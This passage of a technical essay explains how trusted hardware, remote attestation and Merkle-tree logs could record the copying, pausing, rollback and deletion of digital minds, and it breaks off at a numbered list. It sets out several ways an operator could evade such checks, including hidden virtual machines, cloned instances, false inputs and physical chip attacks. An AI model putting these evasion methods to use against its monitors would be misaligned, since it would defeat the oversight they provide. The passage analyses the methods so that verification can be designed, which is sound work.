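# Recording the copying, pausing, speeding-up and deletion of digital minds with trusted hardware

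## What happens to a digital mind that a log could record

A digital mind is a mind that runs as a program on a computer. Engineers might design one from scratch or make an emulation by scanning a brain and simulating it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has yet emulated a human being, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI system has a mind at all. The operator (the party that owns or controls the hardware) can copy, pause, speed up or delete a digital mind without anyone outside the building knowing.

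Two existing technologies, trusted hardware and tamper-evident logs, might together let an outside party (a verifier) check an operator's claims about a digital mind without relying on the operator's word. Trusted hardware is a chip or device that keeps keys and running code out of its owner's reach and can sign a statement of which program it has loaded. A tamper-evident log is a record in which a reader can detect whether an entry was later changed or removed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed something of this kind for digital minds in 2021, but most of the relevant work comes from computer security and from attempts to verify AI computation. Whether that work applies to digital minds depends first on what the log would have to record.

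As of late 2026, brain emulation has reached only the fruit fly, and even that work has large limitations. In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a wiring diagram, or connectome, of the male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. A connectome shows which neurons touch and how often, but not the strength and delay of each synapse or the electrical properties of each cell, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. In March, the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, and showed one walking, grooming and feeding in a simulated body. The underlying model gives every neuron the same threshold and time constant, and only some of its predictions held up in live flies,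 according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. The simulated fly also cannot form long-term memories, as Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reported, so it would lose very little if it were reset. Mineault reviewed a later wave of similar demonstrations and concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

Only simplified models of the brain exist at human scale. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites a supercomputer model of the cerebellum with about 68 billion neurons, which ran 600 times slower than real time. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) states that no method yet records every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain. A Stanford initiative plans to spend five years collecting data for a digital twin of the human brain,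 but *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) notes open questions about its feasibility. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay, predicts the first human brain on a computer within decades, not years.

### A state, a program and seven events

Let S(t) be the state of a digital mind at step t, meaning all the data that someone would need to continue the mind from that moment. Let x(t) be the input at that step: what its simulated eyes receive, say, or a message from outside. A program C computes the next state from these two:

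S(t+1) = C(S(t), x(t))

If the program draws random numbers, their seed is part of the state. The same state and inputs then always produce the same next state, at least on hardware that rounds numbers consistently. An instance is one running execution, in which processors apply C repeatedly. A stored state is only data and stays inactive until someone starts it. The events a log might record are operations on states and instances.

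| Event | What happens in the model |
|---|---|
| Storing a copy | The operator writes S(t) to a second place. No processor applies C to it. |
| Starting an instance | A processor begins to apply C to a stored S(t). |
| Forking | Two or more instances continue from the same S(t). |
| Pausing | The processor stops applying C for a stretch of clock time, and S(t) stays as it is. |
| Rolling back | The operator abandons S(t) and restarts the mind from an earlier state, S(t−k). |
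| Changing the speed ratio | The processor takes more or fewer steps per second of clock time. |
| Deleting | The operator erases every copy of S(t) and everything from which someone could recompute it. |

The speed ratio r is simulated time divided by clock time. If each step simulates δ seconds and an instance runs n steps in T seconds of clock time, then r = nδ/T. A mind running in real time has r = 1, the cerebellum model had r = 1/600, and a paused mind has r = 0.

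The branches of a fork need not start at the same time. An operator can save a mind's state this morning, keep running the mind, and start a second continuation from the saved state ten years later. Two continuations stay identical until their inputs first differ. A rollback is a fork in which the operator restarts the mind from an earlier state and abandons the later one, S(t). If the operator keeps S(t), the abandoned branch is only paused and could resume, but erasing S(t) destroys the last k steps of experience. A record of the restart alone would not show which of these happened. Moving a mind to another machine raises a similar problem, because the operator stores a copy, starts it and then deletes the original. Until the deletion, the operator has two copies of the mind.

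The last row of the table uses a stricter sense of "delete" than the everyday one. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, recommend that AI developers preserve the final state of each instance. Where that costs too much, they suggest keeping enough data to rederive the state exactly, such as the trained model, the random seeds and the user's keystrokes. S(0), C and the full list of inputs together determine S(t), so an operator who wipes S(t) but keeps those three has only made the mind inconvenient to recover.

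A digital mind cannot reliably report whether it has been paused or rolled back. A pause leaves its state unchanged, so the instance resumes with no gap in its memory, and a rollback removes the memory of whatever it undid. An instance could notice a jump in the calendar only if the operator let it, because the calendar reaches it through x(t), which the operator supplies. Bradley and Saad build their paper around a fictional emulation, Emma, whose developers find her most productive at office work when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a holiday. They can put her back in that state as often as they like. Her sincere testimony about how long she has been working would be worthless, so the evidence has to come from the hardware.

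### Why the events may matter morally

Bostrom and Shulman "very tentatively" propose several claims under which the number and speed of instances matter a great deal. One is that two runs of the same program result in "twice as much" conscious experience as one run, other things being equal. They specify in a footnote that if an experience depends on an implementation of some computation, two independent implementations yield twice the amount of experience, with exactly the same character. They also take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of computation, so a run that finishes in half the time contains the same experience as the slower one.

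It follows from those two claims that the total experienced time is the sum, over all instances, of speed ratio times clock time. If an operator declares one instance running in real time for one day but actually runs ten instances at a hundred times real time, the declared total is one day and the true total is a thousand days. Emma's developers put her through about 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years, or more than 5 million years of experience per calendar year. That figure could come from a single extremely fast instance or from many slower ones, so a verifier would need both the count and the ratio.

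A stored copy adds nothing to the sum while it stays stored, but it matters because of what somebody could do with it. Bostrom and Shulman remark that with digital minds, software piracy can amount to kidnapping, since a thief who takes the file can run the person. They also argue that if anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause by copying them, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production of such minds.

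The same paper says digital minds could be "helplessly and invisibly created, imprisoned, severely mistreated", copied against their will or murdered, all inside one computer. It concludes that society needs some way to govern what happens on any hardware that could house them, including privately owned machines. One of its suggestions is a digital inspector with full access, which reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the inspection. A log of events would intrude less, because it would show that an instance started at noon and stopped at four but not what it thought in between.

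Deletion has the most obvious human counterpart, which is killing. Bradley and Saad count wrongful destruction among ten wrongs that developers are likely to commit when they shape a mind like Emma's to human values. Her developers create and wipe many copies before they get a version they like. Bradley and Saad argue that common-sense morality treats destroying a person as a serious wrong unless something like self-defence excuses it. They think the developers could not plead self-defence, because many of the copies were too incoherent to threaten anyone and the later, competent ones posed no immediate danger. Destroying the competent copies resembles assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could one day cause a catastrophe. The developers also created the danger knowingly. Bradley and Saad think a better defence is that the developers treat Emma so badly that continued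 existence would be worse for her than destruction, but a company that says this admits to the other wrongs.

Pauses and rollbacks are harder to classify. Bostrom and Shulman compare a person's survival as an emulation to waking from a coma, which suggests that a pause need not end a person's existence, though it may still harm someone who wakes thirty years after their friends have died. A five-minute rollback resembles mild amnesia, but a fifty-year rollback seems much closer to a death that leaves behind a younger relative. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure but do not say where the limit lies. A useful log entry for a rollback would therefore have to include its length.

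All of this is disputed, starting with the premise that a program can have experiences. Bostrom and Shulman name John Searle and Ned Block among the philosophers whose views they reject. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether and how brains "compute" cognition, and The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026) presents one such debate. If brains do not compute cognition, an emulation may feel nothing, in which case the number of its instances would have no moral importance. Some people accept that programs can have experiences but deny that an exact duplicate adds to the total, or that erasing one of two identical copies kills anybody. The claim about speed assumes that how much a mind experiences depends on the computation and not on the physical time it takes. Bradley and Saad's argument applies ordinary moral judgments about humans to a being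 quite unlike them.

Logging can begin before these disputes are settled. Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own, and by that standard the record is worth having while the question is open. Readers who give duplicates no weight can ignore those entries later, but if the entries were never made, readers who give duplicates full weight cannot reconstruct them.

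### What such a log leaves out

A complete and accurate record of the seven events would not show how well or badly the mind fares. If two instances start together, run at the same speed and stop together, their entries are the same even if one spends the afternoon in a simulated garden and the other is tortured. The difference lies in their inputs and the contents of their states, which the events do not include.

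The seven events also leave out editing. Emma's developers automatically adjust her neural parameters whenever they find a pattern of thought they dislike. In the model, this replaces S(t) with a state that C did not produce. A log that also checked whether each state follows from the one before would reveal the edit. A mind might also create other conscious beings inside its own thoughts, which Bostrom and Shulman discuss as "mind crime", and those beings would never appear in the log as instances.

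Saad and Bradley, the philosophers who invented Emma, also propose a strategy aimed at welfare itself, called Access Monitor Prevent. Its first part allows people to create an advanced digital system only if a series of small changes could turn it into a normally functioning human, preserving its fine-grained functional organisation throughout and never replacing more than a tenth of the system at one step. Nobody has to carry out the series. The condition is there to support an argument known as "dancing qualia". Suppose the human at one end of the series sees red where the digital system at the other end sees green. Somewhere along the series, the experiences of two neighbouring systems must differ noticeably. By switching back and forth between those two, an experimenter could make the colours flip while the subject, whose functional organisation never changes, kept reporting nothing odd.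 Saad and Bradley find this implausible, and infer that the digital system's experiences resemble the human's. Overseers can then monitor the system's functional states and keep it out of those that indicate suffering in humans.

Access Monitor Prevent requires much more than a log does. Overseers have to read the inside of S(t), know what suffering looks like there, and accept the argument about qualia. The strategy also rules out most machine-learning systems, because their architecture has no such path to a human brain. A verifier that records events only needs to tell states apart, count instances and time the steps, which it can do for any program. But overseers can monitor only the instances they know about. An operator could keep one instance in excellent conditions for them to monitor and secretly run a fork of it elsewhere, and monitoring the first instance would not reveal the fork.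 Access Monitor Prevent therefore also needs something like an event log.

### An example emulation

To see what copying or hiding a mind would involve in practice, suppose an emulation has a state of 10 petabytes and needs 10^18 operations per second to run in real time. These assumptions match, to an order of magnitude, the memory and processing estimates in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation* roadmap for a human brain modelled as a network of spiking neurons. Common estimates put the number of synapses in a human brain between 10^14 and 10^15, so 10 petabytes allows between 10 and 100 bytes for each.

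The processing figure could be far too low. The roadmap's estimate for a more detailed model of the cells' electrical behaviour is about 10^22 operations per second, ten thousand times as much, and Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details an emulation needs. Scan data takes up much more space than the state of a running model, because images contain a great deal that the model would not use. Asimov Press cites an estimate of 500 petabytes for the images of a single mouse brain, fifty times the state assumed here for a human one.

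If an AI chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second and has roughly 100 gigabytes of fast memory, a thousand chips have enough processing power to run the mind in real time, but holding its whole state in memory takes a hundred thousand. This agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues, who find that memory and the connections between chips limit simulations on the scale of mammal brains more than processing power does. A machine large enough to hold the mind would have enough processing power to run it at up to a hundred times real time, if data could move between the chips fast enough.

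Saving every state is impractical. At an assumed thousand steps per simulated second, it would take 10 exabytes for each second of the mind's life. Bostrom and Shulman would ideally like every state to be saved, but they acknowledge that this is probably too expensive and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of an AI's running budget on storage. Log entries would therefore have to be short descriptions of states.

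At 100 gigabytes per second, an operator could write a single copy of the mind in about 28 hours, and it would fit on about 330 disk drives of 30 terabytes each. The stored copy would fit in a cupboard and need no power, whereas running the mind from fast memory takes a data centre and the large amount of electricity that one uses.

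## How a chip proves which program it is running

### Hashes and signatures

A log entry can identify a 10-petabyte state by its cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length computed from the data. SHA-256, one of the most common hash functions, produces 32 bytes whether the input is an email or the whole state of the example emulation. Changing one bit of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone who holds the data can recompute its hash and compare it with the one in the log. The hash of a mind can't be turned back into the mind, so a verifier could keep the hashes of a thousand states without being able to read or run any of them.

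A digital signature relies on two matching keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. If somebody alters the message afterwards, the check fails. The signature shows only which key the signer used, so anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

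### The steps of remote attestation

Remote attestation combines hashes and signatures to show a distant verifier what software a machine has loaded. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) outlines the process for a general audience, and Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, goes into more detail. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected part of a chip.) It works like this:

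1. At the factory, the maker fixes a secret key inside the chip, where no software can read it.
2. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, which confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
3. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before that piece runs, and adds the result to a running value, the measurement.
4. The verifier sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
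5. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the version of its own firmware and the verifier's number.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and looks for the measurement on a list of approved programs.

The built-in key usually certifies a second key, which signs the reports, so the verifier checks a short chain of certificates up to the maker's root key.

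The running value in step 3 makes it hard for a program to hide. If M is the current measurement, p is the next piece of software and H is the hash function, the chip computes

M_new = H(M, H(p))

Software can add to M but cannot set it to a chosen value. Once a malicious program starts, it could falsify everything the machine does, but the chip has already mixed the program's hash into M. Without the random number in step 4, an operator could save a good report on Monday, load a different program on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report.

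The Trusted Computing Group stresses that the verifier must be able to grant or withhold something, because a failed check has no effect unless someone acts on it. For AI models, Gloria Z suggests that the model's owner encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to a machine whose report passes. The same arrangement would suit a digital mind. Its state would be encrypted whenever it left a protected chip, and the key would go only to machines running an approved program that writes a log entry each time it starts, pauses or copies the mind. An operator who loaded other software would be unable to read the mind's 10 petabytes of data. Nobody has built this for a digital mind, and it fails if the operator already has an unencrypted copy.

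Someone also has to decide which measurements go on the approved list. A measurement is only a number, and the Trusted Computing Group points out that it becomes meaningful once someone has audited the software behind it. An auditor who reads the source code also needs evidence that the running program came from that code. The best evidence is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the source and get a bit-for-bit identical program. Gloria Z notes that few projects achieve this fully, and that many instead rely on a trusted third party to compile the code. For a digital mind, the auditor would have to read the program C and the logging code around it, but not the mind's state.

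### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and graphics processors

A measurement taken at launch is of little use if the operator can change the program afterwards. On an ordinary server the operator can, because the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) can read and change any program's memory. Trusted hardware therefore also has to block their access to the measured program's memory.

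An enclave protects a single application. Intel's SGX, the best-known example, encrypts the application's memory with keys held in hardware registers that no software can access. Early enclaves had little memory, and developers had to write programs specially for them. Confidential virtual machines, such as those using AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, extend the protection to a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, so ordinary software runs in them unchanged. The hypervisor still allocates memory, disks and processor time, but it can read only encrypted data. But the verifier now has to trust an entire operating system, and a flaw in it could let an attacker switch off checks from inside the virtual machine.

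An emulation would run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, which have their own memory outside the main processor's control. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode with a separate built-in key, certificate chain and firmware measurement. The main processor and the GPU set up an encrypted link, and the verifier receives a report from each. The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs in the same server.

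A verifier would need many of these reports. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the example emulation would fill about 55,000 of these GPUs in nearly 7,000 servers. The Trusted Computing Group warns that large AI machines have almost no slack and that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly rejected. For a digital mind, a false failure could also cause an unwanted pause. If each GPU wrongly failed its check once in 100,000 attempts (an assumed rate), about 42% of attempts to start the emulation would include at least one false failure. The operator would need spare machines, and the verifier would need a rule for distinguishing faults from fraud.

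### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who both work at the company Confidential.ai, measured how much the protection slows down computation in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They ran the same work on one server with eight B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off.

| Work on the B200 server | Throughput lost, or extra time in training |
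|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Language model on one GPU, patched software | under 1% |
| Language model on four GPUs, long answers | about 1.5% |
| Language model on eight GPUs, long answers | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | about 10–13%, but 24% in one low-precision setup |

The protection barely slows arithmetic inside the GPU, but it delays communication. Each command from the processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, so software that sends many small commands slows down a lot. In a synthetic test, a program that sent each command separately ran 2.41 times slower with the protection on, but when Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands together, it ran only 1.04 times slower. Encryption between GPUs reduces bandwidth by 10–18%, and a small write from one GPU to another takes 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

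That last figure matters most for an emulation, because its neurons would constantly send small signals to neurons on other chips. Suppose again that the mind takes a thousand steps per simulated second, and that each step has to wait for one exchange between GPUs. At 14.5 microseconds per exchange, the mind could run no faster than about 69 times real time, compared with about 270 times without the protection. With three exchanges per step, the protected limit would be 23 times real time. The protection would hardly affect a mind running in real time, but an operator who wanted to run a mind very fast would have a commercial reason to switch it off.

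These limits are optimistic because they assume that all the GPUs are in the same server. In confidential mode on this hardware, a GPU cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so traffic between servers must pass through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown, which matters most here because an emulation spread over nearly 7,000 servers would depend heavily on that traffic. A newer standard, TDISP, would bring network cards inside the protected boundary, but the hardware they tested does not yet support it.

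Loading data is also slow. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, copying data from the processor to a protected GPU ran at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without protection. Filling a B200's memory would take between 18 and 52 seconds instead of less than four. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped language models in and out of one H100, an older GPU, and found throughput 45–70% higher with the protection off. An operator who gave several minds turns on the same hardware would face a similar slowdown, whereas one who left a single mind loaded would face it only at the start. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss of throughput on the H100, and that the larger of two models reached its limit with fewer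 simultaneous requests when protected.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report identifies the program, but the program may still have bugs. If the logging code fails to write an entry when two instances start within the same millisecond, the log will be wrong even though every report is genuine. The measurement can also leave out settings that affect the program's behaviour. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits put heavy emphasis on such settings in its audit of the private AI service that Meta built for WhatsApp. A logging program that reads "logging: off" from an unmeasured file would pass every check while recording nothing.

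The report also describes the program as it was at launch. If an attacker later exploits a flaw to change the program in memory, the measurement stays the same, so a new report will not reveal the change. A new report does show that the machine is still responding, but the operator can stop it a moment later. The hypervisor decides when a confidential virtual machine gets processor time, and the machine's own clock may not be trustworthy.

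Counting instances is harder still. Gloria Z points out that a hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine beside the first, with different software and no logging, and neither machine can detect the other. The operator could also start the approved program twice from the same stored data, and both clones would pass the check. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hides 1% of its computing power. In about 100 days, that 1% could exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in a proposed AI treaty. In a data centre that holds a hundred emulations, 1% of the computing power is enough to run a whole person.

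Attestation also does not show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which showed that a client can check a genuine server and still send its data to a different, compromised one. His team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. A verifier who wanted to know what was running in a particular building would need other evidence that the reports came from there.

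Finally, a program can run exactly as approved on false inputs. If the operator supplies a simulated office and a calendar showing the wrong year, the program processes them correctly and the report is genuine. The log could record a hash of each input, which would later show whether someone had altered the input, but not whether it was false to begin with.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs one of the largest systems that use attestation in this way. When an iPhone or Mac needs a bigger AI model than it can run itself, it sends the request to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple announced in June 2024. Apple aims to prevent anyone except the user, including its own staff, from seeing the request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company tries to make this checkable.

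The servers use Apple's own chips, each with a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that holds keys nobody can extract. A server can run only code on a list that Apple has signed for that server. The Secure Enclave loads the list at startup, and nobody can add to it while the machine is running, so a check at launch is a better guide to how the server behaves later. Apple left out remote login and debugging tools, and log messages can leave the machine only in a fixed, audited form.

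Apple publishes the measurement of every software release in a public tamper-evident log. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains the certificates and attested measurements of several servers. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match an entry in the log can read it. If Apple secretly installed a modified version, devices would refuse to send requests to servers running it. If Apple added that version's measurement to the log, outsiders could see that a new release existed and examine it.

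Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or once relevant updates are available if that is sooner. Until then, the public may know a running program only by its hash. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools the company released in October 2024 that let researchers list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the programs and start them on a Mac.

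Apple also tries to protect the hardware from tampering. It photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Apple issues the certificate that users' devices check for only after several teams have inspected the server again on arrival at the data centre, with an outside observer watching. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the request carries no identifying information, so someone who had broken into one server could not easily steer a chosen person's requests to it.

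In June 2026 Apple began moving some of this work to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips, plus an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent makers, so corrupting one of them should not be enough. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers will continue to run alongside Google's.

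The public list of approved programs, the inventory of machines and the outside observer would all carry over to a log for digital minds. The refusal to deal with anything unlisted would too, but it works because the user starts with the data and can decline to send it. The operator of a digital mind may start with the mind, in which case nobody else can refuse. The protection against singling people out would not help, since the operator decides which machine runs which mind. A digital mind also needs its state to survive from one day to the next, sometimes on a different machine, which makes old states available for reuse. Apple's Private Cloud Compute mostly avoids this problem because it deletes each request after answering it.

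### Trust in the manufacturer

All of this depends on trusting the company that certifies the keys. Anyone who can issue the maker's certificates can create a key on an ordinary laptop, certify it as belonging to a genuine chip, and sign a report for any program, and the verifier could not tell that the chip does not exist. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) makes this criticism of Apple's original design, arguing that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple also made the chips, wrote the software and ran the servers. The extension to Google's data centres spreads the hardware across several companies, but Apple still "retains complete control" over the software.

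The Trusted Computing Group argues that attestation gives customers more assurance when one company makes the chip and another operates it, because the two would have to collude to deceive them. It adds that cloud companies increasingly make their own chips. An AI company that ran digital minds on processors it had designed would in effect be certifying its own honesty.

The problem is harder between rival states. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how many emulations each could run, and the evidence came from chips with keys that American companies had certified. Chinese inspectors would have to consider that the American government might compel a company to issue false certificates or build in a hidden weakness. American inspectors would have the same concern about Chinese chips. Using two independent makers would not help if both answered to the same government, as Intel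 and NVIDIA do. Gloria Z concludes that a treaty probably could not rely only on chip makers from one country, and calls trust in the makers' keys the hardest part of the technology to accept.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list security features inside AI chips as one of six ways for states to check each other's large-scale AI work, and think these features could eventually give the smallest margins of error. They describe untrusted suppliers as a severe challenge, and propose separate monitoring devices that both sides have inspected, which would not require trust in the AI chips themselves.

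A more ambitious answer is to make the chips open to inspection. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security chips, and some of these designs are in commercial products. Publishing a design does not show that a factory followed it, and Baker and colleagues say that checking a finished chip against its published design still needs research. Another idea is to derive the secret key from tiny physical irregularities in each chip, so the factory never has to choose or store it. Even then, somebody would have to vouch that a given public key came from a real chip of that kind.

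Even with an honest maker, attestation can fail if the operator attacks the chip directly. Researchers with physical access to servers have broken attestation on current processors. SC Media reported one such attack in 2025 and another in *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* in September 2026. Intel and AMD planned no fix for the first, which also threatened NVIDIA's GPU protection, and replied to the second that they do not defend against attacks requiring physical access. That position may be reasonable when the customer rents a server from a large cloud company, which has little to gain from attacking its own machines. But the operator of a digital mind might have much to gain, and owns the building that houses the chip. A verifier would therefore have to guard the hardware as well, with seals, cameras or on-site inspectors.

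## How the log is written, checked and read

### From a chain of hashes to a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a chain of hashes. Whoever keeps the log (possibly the operator) hashes each new entry e(n) together with the previous result:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), e(n))

Each hash depends on every entry so far. A reader who notes today's hash can return in a year, ask for all the entries up to that point and recompute it. If anyone has since changed or removed one of those entries, or inserted a new one among them, the two hashes will not match.

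Long chains are slow to check because confirming one entry means working through all the entries after it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, replaced the chain with a tree. They say a chain might need 800 megabytes of data to confirm a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, while their prototype returned a proof of 3 kilobytes.

Their design builds on the Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented. Suppose a log has eight entries, e0 to e7. The keeper hashes each entry to get h0 to h7, then hashes neighbouring results in pairs until only one is left:

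- h01 = H(h0, h1), and in the same way h23, h45 and h67
- h0123 = H(h01, h23) and h4567 = H(h45, h67)
- root = H(h0123, h4567)

The keeper signs and publishes the root and the number of entries. To prove that e5 is in the log, the keeper sends e5 and three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The reader then does the following:

1. Hash e5 to get h5.
2. Combine h4 and h5 to get h45.
3. Combine h45 and h67 to get h4567.
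4. Combine h0123 and h4567, and compare the result with the signed root.

An inclusion proof lets the reader check that e5 is in the log without seeing the other seven entries. If the keeper had altered one character of e5, the root the reader computes would not match the signed root.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The proof above has three hashes because the log has eight (2^3) entries. A log with a billion (about 2^30) entries needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

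The keeper provides a consistency proof to show that today's log continues the one the reader saw last month, which an inclusion proof does not show. Suppose the log had six entries when the reader noted its root, H(h0123, h45). It now has eight, and the keeper sends h0123, h45 and h67. The reader checks that h0123 and h45 combine to give the old root, and that all three hashes combine to give the new one. If the keeper had rewritten e2 in between, h0123 would be different and no three hashes would produce both roots.

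Crosby and Wallach also attach labels to the tree's nodes. If each label records whether any entry below that node is a deletion, a reader can ask for every deletion, skip the branches that contain none, and check that the keeper left none out.

Merkle trees already protect the web. Browsers rely on certificates to tell a bank's real site from a fake, but a company that issues certificates can issue a false one by mistake or under pressure. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so that the bank can spot a false one. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), the standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), uses a tree in which each node has at most two children, as above. It also lets a client request an inclusion proof and the matching consistency proof together.

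None of this prevents a keeper from destroying the log. Crosby and Wallach aim only to detect tampering, and they point out that it will go undetected if nobody examines the log. They assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

### Two readers, two logs

A dishonest keeper can maintain two trees. For example, an operator that has declared one instance of a mind might secretly start another, then show the verifier a tree that omits the second start and show the second instance's program a tree that includes it. Both trees carry valid signatures and every proof from either one is correct, so neither the verifier nor the program could discover the fraud alone.

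Readers can catch a keeper who shows them different logs by comparing their signed roots. If two roots cover the same number of entries but differ, they prove that the keeper cheated. If the numbers of entries differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which a keeper who cheated cannot produce. In an earlier draft of the Certificate Transparency standard, Laurie describes this comparison as an efficient way to detect such cheating. In Crosby and Wallach's design, anyone who adds an entry must immediately pass the signed root on to auditors.

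An instance of a digital mind may be unable to pass anything on, because the operator controls its connections to the outside. The comparison therefore has to happen before the instance accepts a root. Witnesses make this comparison. They are independent organisations that each remember the last root they saw from a log. When the keeper presents a new root, a witness asks for a consistency proof from the old one and adds its signature only if the proof is correct. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers check for a quorum of these signatures before they trust an inclusion proof. Witnessing takes very little data. A sample in the specification consists of the log's name, its number of entries (20,852,163), one hash and the signatures.

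The quorum must be large enough that the keeper can't get two conflicting trees signed without corrupting witnesses. Suppose there are ten witnesses and the program requires seven signatures. The keeper would need fourteen signatures for two conflicting trees, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If the program required only five, the keeper could show one tree to half the witnesses and the other tree to the rest, without corrupting anybody. The verifier and the program must also use the same list of witnesses, since the keeper could show a different tree to each of two separate lists.

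Witnesses do not check whether the entries are true. As Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* explains, a witness to a log of device software could not tell whether the software was legitimate. If an operator logged a deletion that never took place, every witness would still sign the new root. Other readers, usually called monitors, have to examine the entries.

### What an entry would contain

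Nobody has standardised a log entry for a digital mind. The following format would cover the seven events described earlier.

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | A random number chosen when the instance starts | Groups the entries for one execution |
| Parent | The instance and entry that the state came from | Connects forks and restarts to their source |
| State | The hash of S(t) | Shows whether two instances continue from the same state |
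| Step count | The value of t | Shows how far the mind has run and how far someone has rolled it back |
| Event | Copy, start, fork, pause, rollback, speed change or deletion | Names the operation |
| Device | The public key of the trusted chip | Shows which hardware made the entry |
| Time | Clock time | Places the event in order and helps to measure speed |
| Signature | The chip's signature on all the other fields | Prevents anyone else from writing the entry |

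With 32-byte hashes, keys and random numbers, an entry takes about 200 bytes. A program that kept running would also write routine entries between events.

Suppose instance A of the example emulation logs a stored copy at step 5,000,000. Ten years later, instance B starts with A as its parent and with the stored copy's state hash and step count. If A is still running, starting B is a fork. If A had already stopped at step 6,200,000, starting B is a rollback of 1,200,000 steps, or 20 simulated minutes at the emulation's rate of a thousand steps per simulated second.

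Some fields are more reliable than others. The operator may control the chip's clock, so witnesses should also record when they signed. A deletion entry shows that the chip signed a claim of deletion, but the operator may still have another copy.

Hashing the state is also slow. The example emulation fills about 55,000 GPUs, which could each hash their own memory and combine the results in a tree. At an assumed rate of 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, this would take nearly four seconds, during which the state would have to stay unchanged. A mind that reported every ten seconds would spend more than a quarter of its time waiting for the hash.

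Keeping a running hash of the inputs would take less computation than repeatedly hashing the full state. The same state and inputs always lead to the same next state, so the last full-state hash and the hash of all inputs since then are enough to identify the current state. The program could hash its full state once a day and at every fork or stored copy, and hash only its inputs in between. An auditor who later obtained the saved state and the inputs could rerun the program from that state and compare the hash of the result with the next full-state hash.

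### The entry that nobody writes

A tree protects an entry only after somebody has submitted it. Crosby and Wallach's design assumes that whoever submits an event does so correctly at the time, and protects the event against that person's later dishonesty. But an operator who wants to hide a fork has no reason to submit the entry.

The remedy is to build the program so that it stops unless it receives a receipt. Christiano's 2021 proposal, *Secure homes for digital people*, contains the main idea. His digital person runs inside a protected program, the controller, which accepts an input only if a trusted device has signed it together with the number of the current step. He adds that a trusted third party could replace the device if the person were willing to wait for a round trip with every new input. A witnessed log could be that third party:

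1. The program runs for a set number of steps and stops.
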